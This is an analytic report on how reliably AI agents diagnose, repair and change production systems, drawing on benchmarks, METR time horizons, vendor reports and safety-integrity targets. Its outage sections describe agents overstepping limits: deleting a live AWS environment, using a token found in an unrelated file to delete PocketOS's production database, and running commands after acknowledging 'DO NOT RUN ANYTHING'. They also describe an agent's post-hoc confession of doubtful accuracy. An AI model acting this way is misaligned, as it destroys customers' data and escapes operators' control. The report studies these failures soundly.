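Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy had risen much more. Their measure of consistent outcomes uses p, the share of successful runs for a task:

```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2
```

A task scores 0 if the model succeeds in half the runs and 0.81 if it succeeds in 95% of them. It scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, because the score measures only predictability.

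The score for rewording is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Unlike a paired test, this ratio would give a perfect score to an agent that solved half the tasks before the rewording and only the other half after it.

The overall reliability score also includes other measures, such as whether the agent takes the same steps each time, how much its costs vary and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Some of these matter less to an operator. An agent that repairs a service correctly every time but by different routes gets a lower score, although customers notice no difference. The variation may still matter a great deal to an auditor who has to reconstruct what happened. The slow rise in the overall score therefore doesn't mean that agents still succeed on one run and fail on the next almost as often as they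 did two years earlier.

Training can make an agent more consistent without enabling it to do many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 507 office tasks in areas such as retail and banking support. One version was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It succeeded more often on a single attempt and was more likely to succeed on all of k attempts at the same task (pass^k). But with 20 attempts per task, both versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once.

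In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 increases and decreases were statistically significant. Even so, an operator who switches to a model with a higher average should retest the old instructions.

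## How well do models diagnose and repair running systems?

An operator's hardest work is often responding to an alarm without instructions. The operator has to work out the cause of the failure from whatever the system has recorded, repair it, and check that the repair worked. Models now do this work, either by diagnosing failures or by acting on the system as agents. In tests they often find the cause, but when many things fail at once they almost never repair anything in time.

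### The case for a model on call

Conventional automation responds to incidents with rules written in advance. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such a program, Runbook, to compare with agents. It looks up each type of alert in a fixed table and takes the action listed there. For example, it rolls a service back to its previous version if too many requests fail, and it restarts anything the table doesn't cover. It can't read logs to find out why requests are failing.

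A language model can trace a fault from one service to another. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of recorded failures, includes a case in which customers of a ticket-booking application can't pay, although the payment service itself works. The cause is a database that has become read-only. To find it, an operator has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the list, and read its log, which records the failed writes to the database. A rule table would need an entry for every such chain of services.

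Models can also read source code, which matters because changes to code and configuration cause many failures. Tian and colleagues cite a study of one large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of the most serious incidents. They also cite SREGym, a test in which agents handle one fault at a time in a live cluster. The best agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of the faults and repaired up to 78.5%. Amazon and Microsoft already offer agents for this work, and several operators have published results from production.

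### One incident from alert to confirmation

One incident in SRE-Marathon, on a demonstration web shop called Online Boutique with 11 services, shows all the steps. In minute 62 of the run, the test program changed the checkout service's configuration to specify a wrong version of the packaged program. Four other faults were active at the time, so the agent saw a mixture of alerts.

The agent, called Keep-agent, grouped the relevant alerts into one incident and identified both the checkout service and the faulty setting. It rolled the service back in minute 65. An automatic check for the original symptom was passing again by minute 70 and kept passing until minute 72, when the test program removed the fault anyway.

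The last step matters because a repair command can run without an error and still change nothing. The Runbook program skips this step and marks an incident as resolved if its action ran, whether or not the service recovered.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, faced the same kind of fault in another application while running on other companies' models. It found the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked. It then chose the right repair, rolling the service back in minute 52, but customers didn't benefit because the fault ended in minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

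### Sixty faults in an hour

Most earlier tests gave an agent one fault and told it there was a problem to solve. Tian and colleagues tested whether agents can keep a service running. In each run, a program injects about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, at an increasing rate, and then monitors it for another 30 minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once. Some are code changes that pass the service's own tests before release, and others are direct interference, such as a broken network connection.

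Every two minutes, the agent receives all the alerts so far and its own notes, then has 110 seconds to investigate and act. Each fault disappears after 4 to 12 minutes, so the agent gets about two to six turns to deal with it.

The score gives credit for three stages in order. The agent has to group a fault's alerts into an incident, locate the fault by naming the right service and the faulty part, and repair it while it is still active. Each stage counts as 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't:

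```
score = 100 × average over faults of
        (grouped + grouped × located + grouped × located × repaired) / 3
```

Tian and colleagues tested Runbook and nine methods that use a language model, running each of the nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent loses half its score if it attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading passwords, but no agent attempted one. The table shows results for Runbook and six of the 18 combinations of method and model, averaged over three applications.

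| Method and model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
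| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

Runbook, the fixed table, repaired the most faults in time, but only 2.4% of them. It also had a higher total score than 17 of the 18 combinations with a model. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times, including in the checkout incident.

Much of Keep-agent's lead comes from conventional code. It groups the alerts with hand-written rules, then calls the model once per turn for a diagnosis and a repair plan. The RAG method makes the same call with a similar prompt but leaves the grouping to the model. It scored 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, compared with 41.3 for Keep-agent, and 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 31.3. A model that reads logs well can still be worse than hand-written rules at sorting alerts by the service they mention.

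The agents that did act usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. One agent ran Kimi K2.5 with ReAct, a method that lets the model alternate freely between reasoning and tool calls. It took 46 actions in its three runs, and 44 of them targeted services with active faults that it never repaired. As faults accumulated, it went from writing 3.9 incident reports per turn to 35.5, but it took hardly any more actions.

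### How much the low repair rates depend on the test

On-call engineers rarely face 60 faults in an hour, and Tian and colleagues designed the schedule as a stress test. They also ran ReAct on shorter schedules, in which every fault stayed active until the end of the run.

| Faults per run | Located | Repaired | All three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
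| About 60 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With five faults, the same agent repaired half of them. The runs also differed in other ways, including how long the agent had for each fault, so the number of faults may not explain the whole improvement. The agent repaired far more faults than it located. A restart or rollback can fix a problem that nobody understands, which helps customers at the time but leaves the operator without an explanation if the problem returns.

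The choice of models also limits what the test shows. Tian and colleagues picked Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they are cheap enough to process large volumes of alerts, and neither is among the most capable models. A stronger model might choose better remedies, but it would have the same 110 seconds. The scoring also treats a correct diagnosis as wrong if it uses unexpected words.

Small differences between methods mean little, because ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on the same application with three different random schedules. The figures for harm to customers are even less certain. Tian and colleagues expressed the number of failed or slow requests in each run as a percentage of the number in a run where nobody intervened. Some methods seemed to make things much worse, up to 150.5% for RAG with Kimi K2.5. But a method called ORBIT never carried out a repair, and its results were still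 92.8% and 98.6%, so the figure can change by several points even when the agent makes no repairs.

### Right answers without the evidence

Cloud-OpsBench tests diagnosis alone, without time pressure or overlapping faults. Wang and colleagues produced 754 failures of 57 types in a real Kubernetes cluster running Online Boutique and TrainTicket, a ticket-booking application with 41 services. For each failure, they recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned, such as logs, settings and source code. An agent can investigate the recording by calling the tools in any order, and every agent has access to the same evidence.

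The agent has to choose the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of possible answers. Joint accuracy counts a case as correct only if both are right. Wang and colleagues also determined in advance which facts would establish each cause, and checked whether the agent had collected them. They allowed for different ways of finding the same fact. The table shows five of the eleven models, with Online Boutique abbreviated to OB and TrainTicket to TT.

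| Model | Joint accuracy, OB | Joint accuracy, TT | Complete evidence, OB | Complete evidence, TT | Joint accuracy, hard TT cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

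The eleven models averaged 0.59 on Online Boutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket, and the best scores were 0.78 and 0.68. GPT-5 solved nearly nine in ten of the easy and medium cases on TrainTicket but none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, the network slows down or a processor is overloaded while every component still reports that it is healthy, so no log entry shows the cause. Several of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

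GPT-5 named the right cause without proving it in 33.1% of all cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket, almost half of its correct diagnoses. The researchers checked 100 such investigations by three models to see whether their own list of required facts was too narrow. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a suggestive log message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes, and in only 5 had it proved the cause in a way the researchers had not anticipated.

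An incomplete investigation matters most if the agent then makes the repair. In one TrainTicket case, a service tried to reach its database on port 34001 (a port is a number that directs a connection to the right program). The agent confirmed that the connection failed and correctly reported that the port was wrong. But it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306, so it lacked the number it needed to fix the problem.

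The software around the model can make investigations more thorough. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it collected complete evidence in 81% of the TrainTicket cases, compared with 38% in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. Joint accuracy rose less, from 0.55 to 0.67.

Written guidance produced small or inconsistent gains. The researchers condensed successful investigations by GPT-5 into runbook-style procedures and gave them to three other models. Average accuracy rose only from 0.70 to 0.71 on Online Boutique and from 0.58 to 0.60 on TrainTicket. Three complete examples of earlier investigations raised it to 0.79 on Online Boutique but lowered it to 0.56 on TrainTicket. A model has to choose the relevant procedure or example before identifying the cause, and different causes can produce the same symptoms.

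### Do arithmetic errors lead to wrong diagnoses?

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) found that arithmetic errors were far less important than other problems in models' diagnoses, even though models make many mistakes with numbers. They gave six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, alerts from 300 recorded faults in two applications. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the models' reasoning records for 16 types of failure.

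Arithmetic errors were rare for every model and every way of running it. The most widespread failures were claims that went beyond the evidence, such as citing an alert that did not exist or naming a cause that came after its supposed effect. Four failures were most closely associated with wrong diagnoses:

- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily
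- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

When one of these reasoning failures occurred, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and a difficult case could cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer. Still, giving such a model a calculator would not fix its main weaknesses.

However, the models had little opportunity to miscalculate in this experiment, because conventional code had already converted the measurements into alerts. The code calculated the average and standard deviation of each measurement, and reported "up" if a value was more than three standard deviations above the average and "down" if it was more than three below. The models only had to interpret these words. An agent that has to calculate whether 12 copies of a service will fit on a node has far more chances to make an arithmetic error.

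Riddell and colleagues classified misinterpreted measurements separately from arithmetic errors. Examples include reading a rise as a fall, or treating a running total as a current level. They found that these errors varied little between models and attribute them to a lack of specialist knowledge.

A wrong number can mislead a diagnosis even when no calculation is involved. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port. The test correctly failed, but an agent could then mistake the failure for a symptom of the incident and base a wrong explanation on it. The agents in Gurram's experiment similarly tended to accept a reply about the wrong city. Wang and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

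The models in Riddell and colleagues' study also diagnosed faults poorly overall. At best, their first guesses named both the right component and the right type of fault in 31% of cases on one application and 3.5% on the other. Removing the logs made models worse at naming the type of fault, and removing the measurements made them worse at locating it. But removing the traces, which record how requests pass from service to service, often improved their answers, apparently because the traces were long and drew attention away from rarer and more important signals.

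### What tools add

Access to tools can matter much more than the choice of model. *OperAID*, a 2026 study by de Castro and colleagues, tested agents on a live 5G core, the central software of a mobile network, running on Kubernetes. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reports that tool access raised the average share of successful repairs from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 experiments. Using a larger model did not guarantee success in these experiments.

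Riddell and colleagues found no such benefit. Models that explored the system with tools were often no more accurate than models that answered at once, and the smallest model was much less accurate with tools. On one application, its top three guesses included the right component in 31% of cases when it answered directly, but in only 5% when it had to write a plan and carry it out with tools.

The two results are compatible. In Riddell and colleagues' study, the models that answered directly had received all the alerts and a full description of the system, so tools would have added no new information. On a live network, an agent needs tools to see the system's current state, which changes from minute to minute. Tools probably help most when they supply facts that the model would otherwise have to guess. Even with tools, the agents on the mobile network failed to repair almost four faults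 in ten.

### Reports from production

The best results come from companies that use agents on their own systems. Balasubramanian summarises four of these systems, KRCA, XiHe, OncallX and DualLane.

| System | Reported use | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KRCA | Six months | Right service in 88% of cases and right type of failure in 79%; diagnosis time down 77.3% |
| XiHe | More than 3,000 incidents in 12 months | 94.6% accuracy; time to find the cause down 25.8% |
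| OncallX | In production | Response in 21 seconds, sorting of incidents in 4 seconds |
| DualLane | More than a year | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests; 7.1% agent-induced errors |

These figures are good evidence that operators find such agents useful. XiHe worked on real incidents, and on far more of them than any benchmark contains. Its accuracy is well above the best scores in Cloud-OpsBench, perhaps because a company can build its own system's history and structure into the agent, and because many incidents resemble earlier ones.

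But Balasubramanian cautions that all these reports come from the operators that built the agents. Nobody has independently replicated the results, and they don't share a common benchmark. A company whose agent performed badly would have little reason to publish the results. The summary is also weak evidence, because Balasubramanian worked mainly from abstracts, with a language model's help, and didn't check the full papers.

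Most of the figures measure speed and diagnosis, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent's own repair worked. DualLane's 7.1% comes closest to measuring this, but Balasubramanian doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of all the agent's actions, about one action in 14 introduced an error. None of the figures measures how many outages agents caused.

Faster diagnosis doesn't always require a language model. Balasubramanian also describes MicroHECL, a 2021 system at Alibaba that follows the dependencies between services. It cut the time to locate a fault from 30 minutes to 5, and its top three answers included the right one in 68% of cases. The incidents and measures differ too much to rank MicroHECL against the newer agents, but a fair test of an agent would compare it with a program like this as well as with unaided engineers.

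### Why long time horizons do not show dependable operation

People who expect agents to soon run infrastructure often cite a measure by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is the length it completes in 80% of attempts. Neither horizon measures how long the model can work without supervision.

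The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months.

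A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails half of 16-hour tasks. On tasks as long as its 80% horizon, it fails one in five, so its chance of completing 30 independent tasks of that length in a row is about one in 800 (0.8^30).

An operator would give an agent shorter tasks to make it more reliable, but may have to shorten them a great deal. METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

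```
success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)
```

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours. The 99% horizon is only about 10 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is less than one minute. A different b would change these figures, and the curve is not reliable so far from the measurements, but the example shows that a 50% horizon guarantees little about rare failures.

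Tasks can also be difficult for reasons other than length. The checkout fault in SRE-Marathon needed a single rollback, which takes an engineer a few minutes at most once the cause is clear. It was hard because four other faults were active, the alerts were mixed together, and the agent had to choose the right remedy within ten minutes.

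## What caused the outages in which AI agents changed production systems?

Agents have also damaged systems that customers were using. In the two best-known cases, at Amazon in December 2025 and at the small software company PocketOS in April 2026, the agent reportedly deleted something a live service needed. Whether a better grasp of language would have prevented the damage depends on what went wrong.

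### Three possible causes

An agent can cause an outage because it misreads an instruction, takes an action nobody requested, or has permissions it should not have. The table gives an example of each, based on the payment-service instruction.

| Cause | Example | What could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread instruction | The agent ends the protection at 03:00 instead of 04:00 | Better understanding of the instruction, or a correct calculation |
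| Unrequested action | The agent deletes another service to make room for the 12 copies | A better sense of what the operator would allow, or a question to the operator |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can delete databases, although it only needs to change the number of copies | Narrower permissions |

These causes often combine. Permissions do no damage on their own, but they determine how much damage a misreading or an unrequested action can do. Two parties can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause, because one blames the action and the other blames the permissions that allowed it.

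Investigators can also find it hard to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or did something nobody requested. An instruction like "fix the login problem" doesn't list the permitted steps, so the agent has to infer which ones the operator would accept. Investigators need the exact wording of the instruction to classify such a case, but companies rarely publish it.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

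In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had interrupted a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, two months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that no second person had to approve the changes, as AWS would normally require.

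Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that AWS gives to a person or program). It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer in one region, that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customers had asked about the interruption. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as adding that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

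The two accounts have much in common. In both, access was too broad, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon also conceded that AI tools were involved when it called their involvement a coincidence, and it did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. A misconfigured role explains how the deletion could reach a live system, but not why Kiro chose to delete anything. Deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary repair in a test environment, and Kubernetes replaces Pods in much the same way, so the plan may have been harmful mainly because Kiro carried it out in production.

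The newspaper's sources claim that the AI tool itself made the damaging change. If so, its involvement was not a coincidence, as Amazon suggests. Amazon's explanation would be reasonable for many other outages. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, and if most engineers use an AI tool, it will be in use during many outages it did nothing to cause.

Several important details are unverified. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders don't know what the engineer asked Kiro to do, exactly what Kiro deleted, or whether Kiro asked for approval. If it did and the engineer agreed, the engineer shares responsibility for the plan. If somebody had switched off the approval step, nobody may have seen the plan in advance. The newspaper gives the duration as 13 hours, while Amazon calls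 the event brief and gives no duration in its rebuttal. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds infrastructure from templates, but gives no source.

Public records of the event don't settle the dispute. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. But a program assigned these labels, and the entry is based on four articles and Amazon's rebuttal.

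Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both denials would be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

Both sides describe excessive permissions in the Cost Explorer case, so the evidence for them is strong. The evidence that Kiro took an action nobody requested comes from anonymous sources. Nothing in either account suggests that Kiro misread its instruction, though nobody can rule out a misreading without seeing the instruction.

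### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Most of what is known about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. On 24 April 2026, he was using the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The production environment, which customers used, ran on the same cloud provider, Railway.

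According to Crane, the agent encountered login details that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do so, it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway a single command, whose core was:

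```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The command identified the volume only by its ID and did not include the word "staging" or "production". The volume held the production database. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

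In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway had recovered the data by then. He explains that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. The dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

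Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments, so each one gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. But a token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, where the database was, and only a limit on the type of operation would have protected it.

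Some engineers blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it". The difference matters for deciding who was at fault, but the agent could do the same things either way. An agent that can read files on a developer's computer can use any working token it finds there, so its real permissions include the permissions of all those tokens.

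### Did the agent misread a clean-up command?

Some press reports attribute the deletion to a misreading. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) states that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". If so, the agent misjudged the instruction's scope, and better language understanding might have prevented the deletion.

Neither Crane's post nor Abdelwahab's reply mentions such a command. Crane writes that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Abdelwahab writes that it "wasn't told to delete a database". Business Today's account also contradicts itself, because it begins by describing a deletion "without any prior instruction". It adds that PocketOS had granted the agent access to Railway, whereas Crane writes that the agent found the token in an unrelated file.

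Errors of this kind can spread into incident databases. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task" and the outage lasted 30 hours. But in his post, Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was running again from the old backup. A researcher who used such summaries to count misread tasks would include this case, even though the agent probably didn't misread its task.

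The best explanation is therefore that the agent did something it wasn't asked to do. But Crane doesn't quote the original instruction, and Abdelwahab may have learned from Crane that the instruction didn't mention a deletion. The agent might still have misunderstood the scope of its task.

One of the agent's rules, as the agent later quoted it, banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting a storage volume did not break the literal wording of this rule. A careful engineer would still have understood that a ban on destroying code also applies to destroying a customer database, and a model that generalised rules in this way might have stopped. Inferring what people want has little to do with reading the words correctly, and Mahowald and colleagues would count it as functional competence.

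### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession and treats it as proof that the agent ignored its safety rules.

The model's reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The text it was responding to would have included the deletion command, the rules and Crane's question, which is enough to produce a convincing apology. Another model that had deleted nothing could probably have written much the same apology from that text.

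The agent's explanation for the deletion may also have come from the wording of its instructions. Its reply opens by quoting a phrase in capitals that forbids guessing, apparently from PocketOS's own instructions, and then describes the deletion as a guess. The agent might have given a different explanation if the instructions had forbidden something else, such as rushing.

An agent's explanation of an action isn't guaranteed to reflect the calculations that led to it, whereas programmers write logging code specifically to record what a conventional program does. *Bad Vibes* (Alvim, 2026) goes too far, though, in arguing that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can, partly because the model inside the agent is frozen. Conventional programs don't change while they run either, yet their logs can be accurate.

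A record of the session could confirm or refute parts of the confession, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. The claim that it guessed is harder to check because it describes the model's reasoning. Any reasoning the agent wrote down before the deletion would be better evidence, since neither Crane's question nor the result could have influenced it.

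### Other reports of damage

An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without changing anything itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, according to Quinn, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had based on outdated internal documentation. The tool may have interpreted both the question and the documentation correctly, and given wrong advice only because the documentation was outdated.

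Amazon says this was the only one of the incidents that involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference later disappeared.

Some agents have acted against explicit instructions. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce the restriction. The acknowledgement suggests that the agent had processed the instruction correctly, so better language comprehension alone would probably not have prevented the commands from running.

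Other cases are known only in outline. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) mentions an agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software) and another that responded to a warning by deleting 87 database tables. Madden blames the tools that let agents do this rather than the agents, but he writes for Prisma, which makes database tools. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss after an agent got access to a production server.

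Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits from making the problem look large. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many changes agents made without causing damage.

### Wrong numbers, units and times

None of these accounts lists a wrong number, unit or time as a cause. In the PocketOS case, the damage depended on the agent copying a long volume ID exactly. With one wrong character, the command would almost certainly have matched no volume and deleted nothing.

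Numerical errors can still do harm because they are harder to notice than deletions. When PocketOS lost its database within seconds, the loss was obvious. A slip such as "512M" for "512Mi" may go unnoticed for weeks. The engineer who then investigates will find an ordinary-looking figure in a file that probably has a colleague's name on it, and will have little reason to suspect an agent.

Even if a company traces such a fault to an agent, the public may never hear about it. AWS did not publish its internal report on the Cost Explorer interruption, and Amazon classified the cause as user error. Crane published his account to warn other companies about Cursor and Railway. Incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, and few journalists would write about a payment service that restarted several times. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kiro uses the broad label "lack of capability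 or robustness", which could equally cover a wrong unit and so wouldn't help a researcher find such cases.

Engineers describe some incidents privately. Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears of agents that delete production data or cause outages, for example by exceeding resources. Some of these outages may have happened because an agent requested far too much memory or too many copies, but Sutter doesn't give the causes.

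Alternatively, such errors may rarely reach production. Operators may not yet let agents set many of these values, reviewers may correct the wrong ones, and the most extreme errors fail immediately. Published incidents can't show which explanation is right. A company could find out by recording, for every change an agent makes, the operator's instruction, the values the agent wrote and any later human correction.

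## How reliable must a critical component be, and can testing show it?

A company that records every wrong value an agent writes still has to decide how many it can accept. Operators of online services usually set limits in minutes of downtime a year, and safety engineers set them in dangerous failures per hour. Tests of language models instead measure the percentage of correct answers. To convert that percentage into downtime or failures per hour, an operator has to know how many instructions the model handles and how much harm each error does. Testing could in principle show that a model meets an ordinary data-centre target, but this could take about 200,000 instructions without an error, far more than any test described so far contains.

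### Availability targets and error budgets

Availability is the share of time during which a service works. Each extra nine in the target cuts the permitted downtime to a tenth.

| Availability target | Permitted downtime in a 365-day year |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes |

Some systems have much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a US air traffic control computer system that was allowed only 3 seconds of downtime a year. It also reports that American telephone switches, which run complex software, kept to a limit of 3 minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

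Many teams call the permitted downtime an error budget, a practice Google popularised. A team with a target of 99.99% that has already had 20 minutes of downtime this year has about 33 minutes left. The team can keep making risky changes until the budget runs out. It then stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Hardware faults, software bugs and human mistakes all use up the same budget, so a model's errors can take only part of it.

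Availability doesn't measure every kind of harm. A payment service can charge customers twice while remaining available the whole time. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a measure that suits the system, such as the rate of failures for a program that continuously controls something dangerous, or the probability of failure on demand for an emergency shutdown system.

The safety standard IEC 61508 uses both of these measures. According to Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, it covers nearly everything with programmable electronics except avionics and medical equipment, and it works by quantifying a risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions that protect people, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting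 people.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure on demand (use at most once a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Even SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows a function in continuous use only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A cluster scheduler wouldn't normally have a SIL, because it doesn't perform a safety function in this sense, but the levels show how much reliability engineers require when a failure can injure somebody.

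### From errors per instruction to downtime

In the tests of the Kubernetes prototype, Claude 3 Sonnet got 95.22% of the values it extracted right. If a model with this accuracy handled 1,000 instructions a day, each containing one value, the expected number of wrong values would be:

```
1,000 × (1 − 0.9522) = 47.8 a day
```

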